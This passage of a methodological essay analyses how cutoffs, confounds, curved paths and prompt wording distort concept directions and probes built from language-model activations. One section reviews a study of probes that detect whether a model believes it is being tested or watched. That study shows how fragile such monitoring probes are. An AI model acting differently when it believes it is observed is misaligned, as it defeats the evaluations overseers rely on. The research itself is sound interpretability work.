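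Extreme sampling can lengthen a classifier's vector by a different amount than the difference in means. One method that Im and Li tested sets the vector's length to the standard deviation of the activations along it. In the running example, that standard deviation is 10% larger in the outer quarters than in the full sample, and 25% larger in the outer tenths. Switching from a median split to the outer tenths would therefore lengthen the difference in means by 120% but the classifier's vector by only 25%. Comparing the two methods at a fixed α could give different results at different cutoffs.

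Researchers can avoid the problem by dividing the difference in means by the gap between the groups' average scores, which gives an estimate of γ. Tuning the strength for each vector also works. Im and Li used separate validation data to choose each vector's multiplier from values between 0.5 and 3, a range wide enough to compensate for most of the difference.

### Why one slope is unbiased and the other isn't

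Preacher states that extreme groups don't bias the regression slope, which is correct when researchers select cases on the predictor. In activation research, this applies to a regression of activations on the score, because the score determines which replies stay. The sample keeps every reply at each remaining score, so the average activation at that score is unbiased.

Most probes predict the score from the activation, as in the personality regressions of Frising and Balcells. For these probes, keeping only replies with extreme scores changes the average score at each value of the activation. For instance, many replies with a projection of 1 have scores near 50, and dropping them raises the average score of the rest.

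With k as the variance of the kept scores and ρ as the original correlation, the slope of the score on the projection becomes

ρk / (ρ²k + 1 − ρ²)

The table gives both slopes for the running example. The last column is the score that the second regression predicts for a reply with a projection of 1.

| Replies kept | Slope of projection on score | Slope of score on projection | Predicted score |
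|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 57.5 |
| Outer quarters | 0.50 | 0.76 | 61.5 |
| Outer tenths | 0.50 | 1.04 | 65.6 |

The correct average for those replies is 57.5, so a probe trained on the outer tenths would overestimate it by about eight points. With many coordinates, the same bias stretches the vector of weights. If the path is straight and the scatter is constant, the weights are still parallel to Ψ⁻¹γ, by the same identity as before. Leaving out the middle replies therefore distorts a linear probe's predicted scores without changing how it ranks replies.

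In this model, the covariance between score and projection rises from 0.50 to 0.93 in the outer quarters, which doesn't fit Preacher's claim that extreme groups leave the covariance unbiased.

### Sliced inverse regression

The difference in means and the LDA direction can differ greatly even when neither depends on the cutoff. Statisticians have a well-developed theory of how the two are related. *Sliced Inverse Regression for Dimension Reduction* (Li, 1991) introduced a method that sorts cases by an outcome, cuts them into slices and averages the predictors within each slice. A difference in means between extreme groups uses only the two outermost slices.

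The theory assumes that the score depends on the activation h only through one projection, β·h, plus independent noise. The dependence can be curved. We call β the readout direction because it is the best direction for predicting the score. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2018) explain in *A convex formulation for high-dimensional sparse sliced inverse regression* that Li's theorem implies that the average activation at any score differs from the overall average by a multiple of Cβ, where C is the covariance matrix of all the activations.

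Li and Dong (2009), in *Dimension Reduction for Nonelliptically Distributed Predictors*, give a short proof. Once we know β·h, the score contains no further information about the activation. The average activation at a given score is therefore the average of E[h | β·h] over the replies with that score. If E[h | β·h] is linear in β·h, it differs from μ by a multiple of Cβ, so the average activation at that score does too.

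The difference in means therefore recovers Cβ rather than β, whatever the cutoff. In the two-coordinate example, the readout direction is (1, 0.25) and the difference in means is (1, 1), 31 degrees away. Sliced inverse regression recovers the readout direction by multiplying the difference in means by C⁻¹ or, equivalently, by standardizing the activations first.

A fair test of the effect of dropping the middle scores has to use the same estimator on the full range and on the outer quarters. An ordinary least-squares regression of the score on activations includes the factor C⁻¹, so it targets β. If a researcher compares that regression on the full range with a difference in means on the outer quarters, the two directions could be 31 degrees apart even though dropping the middle has no effect.

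Li and Dong also note that the slices don't need to get narrower as the sample grows. With a single readout direction, the means of two broad slices lie on the same line as the means of 20 narrow ones. With several readout directions, the slice means may not all lie on one line, but two slices still produce only one vector.

The main assumption is that E[h | β·h] is linear. Li and Dong point out that researchers don't know β in advance, so they effectively have to assume the condition holds for every possible β. That requires the activations to have an elliptical distribution, such as the normal, in which the contours of equal density are ellipses. The condition might fail for replies that cluster by topic or language, although Tan and colleagues say the field regards it as mild.

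*Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais et al., 2026) proves a special case of this theory for refusal directions. The proof uses examples from a model's own fine-tuning data and assumes that their activations are elliptically distributed. It also assumes that refusals and compliant responses are separated by a flat boundary perpendicular to a principal axis of the covariance matrix. The difference in means is then parallel to the readout direction, because β is an eigenvector of C and multiplying it by C changes only its length. The paper describes the assumption about the boundary as mild in that the axis doesn't need to have high variance, but it still seems demanding, since most directions in a 4,096-dimensional space aren't principal axes.

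### Curved paths

Now suppose the average activation bends as flattery increases:

E[h | s] = u·s + 0.2·v·s³

Here u and v are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The path points along u at a score of 50, but 31 degrees away from u at a score of 65 and 67 degrees away at 80. For symmetric tails of a normal distribution that begin x standard deviations from the mean, the angle between the difference in means and u satisfies

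tan(angle) = 0.2(x² + 2)

Stricter cutoffs increase x, which rotates the direction towards v. The table also gives the angle for a regression of activations on the kept scores.

| Replies kept | Difference in means | Regression on the kept scores |
|---|---|---|
| All (median split for the difference in means) | 22° | 31° |
| Outer quarters | 26° | 33° |
| Outer tenths | 36° | 40° |

The path is curved, so it has no single true direction. Each of these directions is an average of the path's directions at different scores, and the averages differ in how much weight they give to extreme replies, which full-range regression also weights heavily. If we treat regression's 31 degrees as the standard, the median split is off by 9 degrees and the outer quarters by only 5, so dropping the middle half brings the difference in means closer to the full-range result. Dropping the middle 80% overshoots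 it by 5 degrees.

These differences look small as cosine similarities. The directions from the outer quarters and full-range regression have a cosine of 0.996, and those from the median split and the outer tenths have a cosine of 0.97. Any of these directions would also rank average replies in the right order, since both s and s³ rise with flattery. The main practical problem is that near the middle of the scale, around a score of 50, the projection onto the direction from the outer tenths rises only 81% as fast as the projection onto u.

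The coefficient of 0.2 is arbitrary, and real concepts could bend more or less. Still, the example shows that a high cosine between the directions found at two cutoffs is weak evidence for a straight path, because the path here turns by 67 degrees between scores of 50 and 80 while the cosines are all at least 0.97.

### Unequal tails

A path can also bend the same way at both ends. Suppose that

E[h | s] = u·s + 0.2·v·s²

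Activations could contain an s² term along v if replies at both extremes share something that middling replies lack, such as strong emotion. With symmetric tails, the average of s² is the same in both groups, so the v terms cancel and the difference in means points exactly along u at every cutoff.

The terms no longer cancel when one tail is further from the mean than the other. The tails were unequal in *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (Ghosh and Jiang, 2026), which used human ratings of how concrete words are, from 1 to 5, to find a concreteness direction in four families of models. The high group contained sentences whose target noun was rated 4 or more, and the low group contained those whose target noun was rated 2 or less. The nouns have a mean rating of 3.52 and a standard deviation of 1.01, so the high threshold is about 0.5 standard deviations above the mean and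 the low one is about 1.5 below it, even though both are one point from the middle of the scale.

The two groups are similar in size, with 2,256 and 2,116 sentences, but that doesn't make their average scores equally far from the mean. If the ratings were normally distributed and the quadratic path above applied, these thresholds would put the difference in means about 9 degrees from u. This is a rough guide, because ratings that stop at 5 with a mean of 3.52 can't be normally distributed, and nobody knows whether concreteness follows such a path. Ghosh and Jiang had a graded rating for every noun and trained a nonlinear model to predict the ratings from activations, so they could have fitted a direction to the full range of ratings for comparison.

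Taking equal shares from the top and bottom doesn't guarantee symmetric tails either. If flattery scores follow the exponential distribution from the earlier example, the top quarter is further from the mean, on average, than the bottom quarter. On the quadratic path, the difference in means would be 8 degrees from u for a median split, 11 degrees for the outer quarters and 18 degrees for the outer tenths. The direction from full-range regression would be 22 degrees from u, because a few replies with very high scores have a large influence on it. Keeping the middle-scoring replies therefore doesn't protect against this effect, at least when the scores are skewed.

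### Uneven scatter

The LDA result above requires the scatter around the line to be the same at every score, but the difference in means doesn't require this because it uses only the averages. Suppose γ is (1, 1), the two coordinates vary independently around the line, and the variance is 1 for the first coordinate and 1 + s² for the second. The second coordinate is then noisier among very flattering and very unflattering replies, which might happen if replies near the midpoint are all fairly bland.

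The difference in means is 45 degrees from the first axis at every cutoff. LDA gives less weight to the noisier coordinate, and stricter cutoffs make the second coordinate noisier, so its direction rotates:

| Replies kept | Angle of the LDA direction from the first axis |
|---|---|
| Middle half only | 41° |
| All | 27° |
| Outer quarters | 19° |
| Outer tenths | 13° |

Each probe direction fits the replies it was trained on. A probe trained on the outer tenths gives little weight to the second coordinate, although that coordinate is almost as useful as the first for replies in the middle half. The direction from a least-squares regression of the score on activations would rotate in the same way. So even on a straight path, dropping the middle can change the direction of a linear probe without changing the direction of the difference in means.

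### Small samples in many dimensions

The results so far describe what happens with unlimited data. In a finite sample, random errors also tilt the direction, and with thousands of dimensions these errors can add up to a large angle. For a difference in means on a straight path with constant scatter, the typical angle between the estimate and γ satisfies roughly

tan²(angle) = R / (N × efficiency)

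N is the number of scored replies. The efficiency, derived earlier for a difference in means, is 0.64 for halves, 0.81 for quarters and 0.62 for tenths. R is the total variance of the activations in directions perpendicular to γ, divided by the squared length of γ.

In the running example, γ has length 0.5 in units where the activations have variance 1 along γ. If there are 99 other directions with the same variance, R is 396. With 10,000 scored replies, the error is about 14 degrees for a median split, 12 for the outer quarters and 14 for the outer tenths. If there are 4,095 other directions, the error for the outer quarters is 55 degrees. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so 55 degrees is probably an overestimate. But even 12 degrees is more than the 5-degree gap between the outer quarters and full-range regression in the cubic example.

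Strict cutoffs reduce the error when the number of activations that can be recorded is limited. With R at 396 and 500 recorded replies, the typical error is 48 degrees for a median split of a random sample, 35 degrees if the replies come from the outer quarters of a larger pool, and 27 degrees if they come from the outer tenths. On a curved path, a researcher who can record only a few activations might reasonably accept some rotation from a strict cutoff to get much less random error.

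Probe weights tend to be less stable than differences in means. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) repeatedly split its data in half by topic, fitted a direction to each half and measured their agreement by cosine similarity. For English text and last-token activations in a model labelled E2B, agreement was 0.858 for the difference in means and 0.516 for logistic regression. For Hausa, the figures were 0.708 and 0.298. The comparison used one fixed penalty and layers that weren't chosen to make the probe stable, so the gap might be smaller with more tuning. We would still expect some gap, because fitting a classifier involves estimating not only two averages but also how thousands of coordinates vary together.

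For Yoruba, two halves of the same data produced nearly unrelated directions. Their agreement was 0.105 for the difference in means and −0.016 for logistic regression, so comparing cutoffs would show very little.

More examples help, though the gains can be modest. *SWEET* (2026) describes a method that edits model weights to reduce reliance on spurious features, using directions extracted from 20 pairs of responses. Increasing the number of pairs from 20 to 50 raised the average cosine with a direction from separate reference pairs by 0.028 to 0.044 in the five models tested.

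### Tests on real activations

No published study seems to have computed directions from one set of activations at different cutoffs, including the middle-scoring replies, and reported the cosines between them. Someone may have tested this informally, since it takes little effort with scored replies and saved activations.

The closest published test is in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, which extracted directions for personality traits from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its main analysis kept responses that a judge scored below 30 or above 70. The paper then tried stricter cutoffs of 20/80 and 10/90 on 112 traits that had enough responses under all three rules. For each rule, it calculated the correlation between the directions for every pair of traits. These correlations barely changed. Those under the 30/70 rule correlated at 0.998 with those under 20/80 and at 0.978 with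 those under 10/90.

This is encouraging, but the individual directions could still have changed. If stricter cutoffs rotated all of them together, the correlations between traits would stay the same. The paper also acknowledges that it couldn't compare any of these directions with one computed from the full range of responses, because it had saved activations only for responses that passed the 30/70 filter. The 112 traits are probably among the easiest to express strongly, since the other 273 traits in the main analysis didn't have enough responses under all the rules.

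The paper also tests a fixed number of the most extreme responses at each end. The correlation with the 30/70 version was 0.958 with 10 responses per end, 0.972 with 20 and 0.980 with 30. The lower figures could come from a bent path or from having fewer responses, and the design can't separate the two. Random subsets of the same sizes would have helped distinguish them.

Bodin and colleagues compared selected examples with random subsets of the same size, but they ranked examples by how likely the model was to have seen them in training, not by a behavioural score. The top-ranked examples gave steering vectors about as good as those from random subsets in Tülu-3-8B, but worse ones in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Bodin and colleagues suggest that the selection may have shifted the group means too far. If so, selecting examples within each group can make a direction worse, although these results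 are only weak evidence about selection by extreme scores.

Other choices in building a dataset can rotate a direction by more than the cutoff does in the cubic example. *Attribute-Based Activation Steering of LLMs for Group-Specific Explanation Generation* (2026) changed which language model extracted the attributes used to build its steering vectors. For Qwen, the new vectors had cosines of 0.90 and 0.85 with the original (angles of about 26 and 32 degrees), which the paper describes as highly similar. The personality study built each trait's direction from role-play of several characters. Directions for the same trait from different pairs of characters had a median correlation of only 0.595, though part of the difference between them must be sampling noise.

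A good test of the cutoff would also need to measure sampling noise. In the cubic example, the directions from the outer quarters and the outer tenths have a cosine of 0.985 with unlimited data. With R at 396, two independent samples of 10,000 scored replies would typically give directions with a cosine of about 0.95, even if both used the outer quarters. Using the same replies for both cutoffs would remove some of this noise, and repeating the comparison on random subsets of equal size would give an estimate of the rest.

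## What else differs between the two extremes?

If very flattering replies also tend to be longer or warmer, or are less often refusals, a flattery direction computed from the difference in means will partly be a direction for length, warmth or compliance. This error can also occur when all the replies are used. Keeping only the extremes makes it worse when the replies at one end are a different kind of text, but in the simplest case it doesn't increase the error.

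### A second trait

Suppose flattery is trait A and warmth is trait B, with standardized scores a and b that have a correlation of r across all the replies. Suppose also that each trait moves the average activation along its own straight line:

E[h | a, b] = μ + aγA + bγB

The researcher selects replies on a alone. If the two traits have a linear relationship, replies with a flattery score of a have an average warmth of ra, so

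E[h | a] = μ + a(γA + rγB)

This is the straight path from the previous derivation, with γA + rγB in place of γ, so the difference in means is parallel to γA + rγB at every cutoff. If γA and γB are perpendicular and equally long, the tangent of the angle between the estimate and γA is the correlation r. The estimate is then off by 6 degrees for a correlation of 0.1, 17 degrees for 0.3 and 27 degrees for 0.5.

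Neither more data nor full-range sampling fixes this. A median split, a comparison of the outer tenths and a regression of activations on all the flattery scores would converge on the same wrong direction. The error is also large compared with the effect of the cutoff. In the earlier example of a cubic path, switching from full-range regression to the outer quarters rotated the direction by only 5 degrees.

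LDA and least-squares probes do somewhat better because they also use the variation in warmth among replies with the same flattery score. Let σ² be the variance from all other sources along each of the two vectors, divided by the squared length of γA. These estimators then point along

(1 − r² + σ²)γA + rσ²γB

With a correlation of 0.5, the error is 16 degrees if σ² is 1 and 22 degrees if σ² is 3, the noise level in the running example. The error approaches zero only when the activations contain very little noise. Under this model, regressing the activations on both scores would recover γA exactly, but a researcher could do this only if they had thought to score warmth.

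### Length and judge bias

Whether a second trait counts as an error depends partly on why it accompanies the first. Flattering replies, for example, may be longer because praise takes words. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) makes this argument about prompts that assign a model a persona, which produced systematically longer responses. The paper treats length as a mediator (a step between cause and effect) rather than a confound. It still checked whether length explained the results, and adjusting for length changed the odds ratio for having a persona only from 0.124 to 0.127 in about 33,000 observations of individual task constraints.

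A flattery probe that partly measures length might work well as long as flattering replies stay long, but it would miss short flattery and could flag long replies that contain none. Length is therefore a problem in a direction meant to track flattery alone, even if it is a mediator.

A judge model's bias can add a second trait to the concept direction even when the two traits are unrelated in the replies. Suppose the judge's score is proportional to true flattery plus c times length, where flattery and length are in standard units, independent and normally distributed. Selecting extreme groups by this score gives a direction parallel to γF + cγL, where γF and γL are the vectors for flattery and length. If these vectors are perpendicular and equally long, a fairly small bias of c = 0.3 puts the direction 17 degrees away from γF. Random error in the scores doesn't change this angle.

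The cutoff again makes no difference here. But if flattery has an upper limit and length doesn't, the highest scores will increasingly come from unusually long replies, so a stricter cutoff will make the direction worse.

### When stricter cutoffs make it worse

For any two traits that each move activations along a straight line, the difference in means is

w = (gap in average a) × γA + (gap in average b) × γB

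The angle depends only on the ratio of the two gaps. When b rises linearly with a, the ratio stays the same whatever the cutoff. When b changes mainly in one tail, a stricter cutoff can increase b's gap relative to a's.

Refusals are a plausible example. A judge might give a refusal a very low flattery score because it contains no praise, even though a refusal is a different kind of text from a plain answer. Suppose 3% of the replies in the running example are refusals, all spread evenly through the bottom tenth of flattery scores. Suppose also that refusing moves the activation perpendicular to the flattery direction, five times as far as one standard deviation of flattery does.

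| Method | Refusals in the low group | Angle from the flattery vector |
|---|---|---|
| Median split | 6% | 11° |
| Outer quarters | 12% | 13° |
| Outer tenths | 30% | 23° |
| Regression on all replies | no groups | 15° |

The outer quarters do slightly better than full-range regression here, and the outer tenths do much worse. The proportions are invented, but they illustrate how a rare kind of text can make up a large part of an extreme group. A researcher could easily miss such text in a random sample of all the replies, but would probably notice it in a sample of the low group.

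*PERSONA* used opposed system prompts to find personality vectors. Its scoring rubric has the judge answer "REFUSAL" instead of giving a score when the model clearly refused, so refusals can be separated from replies that really are low on the trait.

Some overlap between a trait and refusal may be genuine. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) found cosines of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen between the directions for a compliant persona and for refusal. The cosines between these directions and a random vector were all below 0.04 in magnitude. A compliant persona would be expected to refuse less, so the overlap could be part of the concept. It could also come from refusals among the examples used to build the persona direction, and the cosine alone can't show which explanation is right.

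### Equal cells

Researchers who know that two traits are correlated may try to balance them, which can lead to the opposite mistake. MacCallum and colleagues describe a 1968 study in which Arthur Jensen examined how intelligence and socioeconomic status relate to rote learning. Jensen chose equal numbers of people for each of the four combinations of high or low intelligence and high or low status. Humphreys and Dachler objected in 1969 that this made intelligence and status uncorrelated in the sample when they may well be correlated in the population. They called this a pseudo-orthogonal design and showed that ignoring the correlation would bias the estimated differences between group means.

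Preacher and colleagues connect this problem to extreme groups and warn that it can severely bias both standardized and unstandardized effects. Their usual remedy for inflated effect sizes, reporting raw regression weights, is therefore not enough here.

In the running example, suppose flattery and warmth have a correlation of 0.5 and the researcher keeps only replies that fall in the top or bottom quarter of each scale. Of 10,000 replies, about 1,200 would be high on both and another 1,200 low on both. Only about 180 would be flattering but cold, and another 180 warm but unflattering. The correlation between the high and low labels is 0.74 if the researcher keeps all of these replies and zero if the researcher keeps 180 of each kind, so neither figure is a good estimate of the original 0.5.

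Equal cells help the researcher find the flattery vector itself. Both flattery groups now contain the same mix of warm and cold replies, so the difference in means is only 7 degrees from γA, compared with 27 degrees when the researcher selects on flattery alone. The remaining error arises because replies within a cell vary in flattery and warmth. Replies that are high on both traits average 1.38 standard deviations above the mean on each, while flattering but cold replies average only 1.07 standard deviations above the mean on flattery.

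MacCallum and colleagues give a numerical example of the same problem. They constructed two predictors with a correlation of 0.5, with the second unrelated to the outcome once the first was taken into account. A regression on the full scores correctly gave the second predictor a weight of 0.00. After both predictors were split at the median, an analysis of variance found a significant effect of the second (p = 0.02). A "high" or "low" label keeps only part of the information in the first predictor, and the second predictor's label contains some of the missing information because the two are correlated.

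The design affects comparisons between directions even more. Suppose the researcher also extracts a warmth direction, and the true vectors are perpendicular. If each direction comes from selecting on its own trait, the cosine between them is

2r / (1 + r²)

which is 0.80 for a correlation of 0.5. If both come from the equal cells, the cosine is only 0.25. The same model and the same pool of replies could therefore support a claim that flattery and warmth are closely related or a claim that they are nearly independent.

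Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues found nearly perpendicular directions for praise and agreement, which supports the view that a model can represent the two separately. Because the researchers added the praise themselves, the result doesn't show how often the two occur together in ordinary replies.

### Nearly perpendicular trait vectors

*PERSONA* describes its ten personality vectors as approximately orthogonal, but it reports large cosines for some pairs: 0.601 between "nervous" and "careless", 0.635 between "outgoing" and "careless", and 0.751 between "calm" and "dependable". The paper attributes these to associations in the model's training text, such as descriptions of anxious people who lose concentration.

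These figures are cosines between vectors, not correlations across responses. By the formula above, perpendicular trait vectors would produce a measured cosine of 0.601 if nervousness and carelessness had a correlation of just 0.33 in the responses. The cosine could equally well arise because the model represents the two traits with overlapping vectors. Scoring every response for both traits would help separate these explanations.

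*PERSONA* also measured the side effects of steering. Adding twice the "nervous" vector raised the average nervousness score from 13.0 to 96.8 and the carelessness score from 2.8 to 18.2. The unintended rise of 15.4 points in carelessness was 18% of the intended rise of 83.8 points in nervousness. The "compassionate" vector had a small side effect on extraversion. Each unit of it raised agreeableness by about 5.3 points and extraversion by 0.6. This is limited evidence for the causal independence that the paper claims, because the experiment covers a single pair and agreeableness started at 91 out of 100, which left little room for the intended effect.

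Adding the "nervous" vector raises carelessness much less than expected from its cosine with the "careless" vector. If the vectors are about equally long, adding the "nervous" vector twice moves the activation 1.2 times as far in the "careless" direction as adding the "careless" vector once. Yet it raised carelessness only to 18.2, compared with 83.8 for the "careless" vector. Cosines between trait vectors therefore seem to be a poor guide to the effects of steering.

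A much larger experiment supports this. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, built difference-in-means directions from prompts that expressed or suppressed each of 67 behaviours. In three models, they steered along each direction that worked and had a judge score all 67 behaviours. They found a statistically significant side effect in 33% to 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours they tested, typically 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4. The cosine between raw directions explained at most 19% of the variation in these effects, and the best alternative measure of similarity explained 23%.

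A similarity measure can't predict side effects much better, because they are often asymmetric. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't predict both results.

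One broad pattern, roughly the contrast between elaborate and terse replies, accounted for about 64% of the variance in the side effects of steering, but response length accounted for at most 19% of the measured couplings between behaviours. In text generated without steering, the main pattern accounted for only 9–10% of the variance across the same behaviours, so much of the coupling arises during steering rather than simply reproducing traits that already occur together.

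Small cosines between steering vectors don't guarantee that their effects are independent. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), the largest cosine between any two of five steering vectors was 0.086, but steering one trait still affected the others. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) removed the part of each steering vector that lay along the direction for an untargeted behaviour, but that behaviour still appeared at rates of up to 80%.

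Removing the shared part can also replace one error with another. In the two-trait model, the flattery direction is γA + rγB and the warmth direction is γB + rγA. Projecting the second out of the first leaves a multiple of

γA − rγB

With a correlation of 0.5, this is still 27 degrees from γA, but on the other side, so steering towards flattery would now reduce warmth. The vector is also 40% shorter. This may be one reason why *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found much weaker steering after making all its trait directions perpendicular. The paper itself suggests the procedure moved the vectors outside the model's natural range of activations.

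Researchers disagree about how closely personality directions overlap. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) contrasts *PERSONA*'s use of orthogonalized vectors with work by Bhandari and colleagues, who found that directions for the Big Five personality traits depend on one another. Frising and Balcells found little cross-talk between their Big Five directions. They computed these directions with regressions that included characters with middling scores. Some of the disagreement could come from sampling, because different sets of prompts or characters produce different correlations between traits. The low cross-talk can't be attributed to the middling characters alone, because the regression also adjusts for covariance and averages away much of the noise.

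### The wording of the prompts

When researchers use opposed prompts to elicit the two extremes, the groups also differ in prompt wording. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compared a direction taken from task instructions with one taken from a model's own choices. After twelve directions for shortcuts were removed, the instruction-based direction kept 32% of its effect on behaviour, while the choice-based direction kept 74%. The paper concludes that the instruction-based direction relied largely on cues about quantity.

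Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, gives the most direct evidence that wording matters. Like Nguyen and colleagues, Noël studied probes for whether a model is being tested. Noël wrote six framings that presented a task as an evaluation and six that presented it as ordinary use. For example, one evaluation framing warned that human supervisors were watching the session, and one ordinary framing described a private chat with someone going about their day. Pairing each evaluation framing with each ordinary one gave 36 contrasts, all with byte-for-byte identical task text.

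For ten models, Noël computed a direction for each pair of evaluation and ordinary framings by taking the difference in mean activations. Directions from the same pair, computed on separate halves of the tasks, had an average cosine of 0.9995, while those from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37 (about 68 degrees). The evaluation framing accounted for 40% of the variance in the directions and the ordinary framing for 32%, while 27% was common to all the framings.

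The low cosine might come from averaging activations over all the prompt's tokens, which include those of the framing. Noël therefore repeated the comparison using only the last token, and the cosine across framings was still just 0.35.

The framing also changed conclusions about model size. Noël scored each direction by how well it separated 400 other prompts labelled as testing or deployment, taking the AUROC furthest from 0.5 at any layer. Across four Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between this score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and was positive for 21 contrasts and negative for 15. Changing only the ordinary framing, while keeping the supervisor framing, moved it from +0.94 to −0.82. Two earlier studies reported correlations with opposite signs, both within Noël's range.

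When Noël divided the 400 scoring prompts in half, the 36 slopes from one half had a correlation of 0.78 with those from the other. The slopes therefore depend much more on the framing than on which prompts were in the test, although a correlation across four models could easily be noise.

The 400 scoring prompts also have a confound, because the testing prompts are multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts are real user requests. A classifier that only counted words could therefore separate them with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël also rebuilt one earlier study's directions after randomly flipping the labels, which removed any information about evaluation. These directions still reached 70–116% of that study's published scores. Word counts separated a widely used set of harmful and harmless instructions just as easily, and length alone gave an AUROC of 0.80.

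### Generalizability theory

Noël analyses these results with generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. The theory replaces the single error term of classical test theory with separate terms for facets, the choices a researcher makes when measuring something. Noël treats the model as the object of measurement, and the framing and the test items as facets. Sunkavalli uses the same kind of analysis to divide the variance in essay scores among essays, judges and repeated runs.

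A facet can affect scores in two ways. A framing that raises every model's score by the same amount doesn't change their ranking. A framing that raises some models' scores more than others' does, and the theory counts this as an interaction between model and framing. With k framings and n blocks of items, the reliability of a ranking is

Eρ² = σ²m / (σ²m + σ²mf/k + σ²mi/n + σ²res/(kn))

The σ² terms are the variances due to the models (m), the interaction of model with framing (mf), the interaction of model with items (mi), and everything left over (res). A value of 1 would mean a perfectly reliable ranking.

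Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the total variance in Noël's main design. With one framing and one sample of items, as in the earlier studies, Eρ² was 0.018. Adding unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, which implies that the interaction between model and framing has about 47 times the variance of the models. Adding unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541, which is the argument for varying the prompts. Papers also often leave out details such as whether to drop tokens that contain only spaces. When Noël included 12 implementations consistent with one published description, the choice among them accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other source.

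The exact percentages are uncertain because the main design has only four models from one family. In later tests, the models accounted for 3.2% of the variance in the Qwen3 family (Eρ² = 0.067) and 13.1% in OLMo-2 (Eρ² = 0.263). Both families again showed both positive and negative trends with model size. Noël also designed the framings rather than drawing a random sample of those that researchers would write.

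Noël's contrasts are elicited, with no behavioural score and no cutoff, so they don't measure the effect of dropping middling scores. Because the task text is identical, only the framing can produce a direction, which helps explain the cosine of 0.9995. In one earlier study's contrasts, where the items varied, a direction from a single item had a cosine of only 0.138 with the full direction.

Selecting natural replies by score avoids giving each group a fixed framing. But the judge's instructions might have a similar influence, since a rubric that defines flattery as praise would produce different extremes from one that defines it as insincere praise. Testing this would require scoring the same replies with several rubrics and comparing the resulting directions.

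## Can two extremes hide graded or curved structure?

Yes, the activations of very flattering and very unflattering replies can look the same whether flattery increases along a straight line, increases along a curve, or comes in two or more separate kinds. In each case, a straight line connects the two groups' averages, so a difference in means exists, and a probe can separate the groups well. Researchers would need replies with middling scores to distinguish these structures.

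| Structure | Average activation of replies scoring near 50 | Individual replies scoring near 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight continuum | Halfway between the two groups | Scattered around that average |
| Curved path | Off to one side of the halfway point | Scattered around that average |
| Two kinds | Halfway, if both kinds are equally common there | Near one group or the other, with few in between |
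| A third kind in the middle | Usually off to one side | Scattered around that average, with a gap on either side |

The average of the middling replies falls halfway between the extremes both on a straight continuum and in an even mix of two kinds of reply, so the researcher also has to look at the spread to tell them apart. If the two kinds are four standard deviations apart, the standard deviation of the middling replies along the line between them is 2.2 times what it would be on a continuum.

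### Two clusters from one distribution

The flattery scores in the running example have a single peak at 50. The scores in the outer quarters have two peaks, with a gap between about 40 and 60 where the researcher removed the replies. The projections can also split into two peaks, even though the researcher didn't select on them directly. Under the normal model, this happens for the outer quarters if the correlation between projections and scores is above 0.66, and for the outer tenths if it is above 0.51. The correlation in the running example is 0.5, so a slightly better direction would produce two visible clusters in the outer tenths from one continuous quantity.

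Formal tests give the same false result if the researcher applies them after the cut. A mixture test fits one normal distribution to the data, then a sum of two, and checks whether the second fits better by more than its extra parameters would explain. For the 5,000 scores in the outer quarters, the sum of two raises the log-likelihood by about 1,600. The Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters, requires a rise of only about 13. For the full 10,000 scores, which come from a single normal distribution, the second component barely improves the fit.

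Plotting the same examples used to compute the direction can produce clusters from pure noise. If a researcher randomly splits 500 replies into two equal groups, and the activations have 4,096 independent coordinates with equal variance, the groups will be about 5.7 standard deviations apart along their own difference in means. New replies split the same way will show no separation along that direction. Real activations vary mostly in far fewer directions, so the effect should be smaller, but a plot of clusters is still informative only if it uses held-out examples.

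A single peak is also weak evidence, because two equally common kinds that are normally distributed with the same spread produce one peak unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart.

### Why psychologists distrust the gap

Preacher and colleagues point out that researchers who use extreme groups assume the relationship has the same form in the omitted middle as in the tails. They credit Quinn McNemar with arguing in 1960 that omitting a segment where the relationship may bend essentially forces it to look linear. Feldt, whose calculations did much to support the design, wrote in 1961 that researchers should consider it "only when the assumption of linearity is strongly tenable". Preacher and colleagues also mention a 1977 paper in which Sorrentino and Short describe a relationship that is strong in both tails but has no stable form in the middle.

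The argument is correct for the difference in means and for any probe that uses only the labels "high" and "low", since two averages can't distinguish a line from a curve. It is too strong when researchers keep the numerical scores, because a curve also bends within each tail. If activations follow a quadratic curve, the top and bottom quarters together retain 63% of the full sample's information about how much it bends, and the top and bottom tenths retain 29%.

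That calculation is valid only if the curve stays quadratic across the gap. A step or a third kind of reply confined to scores between 40 and 60 would not show up in the tails. Preacher and colleagues note that few researchers would look for such structure once they have chosen a design built around a linear effect.

### Tests for real categories

Some psychologists defend using extreme groups by arguing that a trait has two types, and that the scores look continuous only because of measurement error. Preacher and colleagues reply that researchers usually assume such types, known as taxa, without testing for them. They think true dichotomies are uncommon in psychology. They cite self-monitoring, which is how much people adjust their behaviour to a situation, as a trait with some evidence for two types. A 1985 analysis suggested two categories, but a 1989 paper disputed this.

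Even if two types exist, equal-sized extreme groups may not match them. Suppose 25% of people are the low type and 75% are the high type. If the "low" group is the bottom third of scores, at least a quarter of its members would be the high type.

Taxometric tests, which the psychologist Paul Meehl developed, look for types more directly. One of them needs three measures of the same trait. The researcher sorts cases by the first measure, cuts them into slices, and calculates the covariance of the other two within each slice. If the measures are unrelated within each type, the covariance in a slice is

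q(1 − q) × d₁ × d₂
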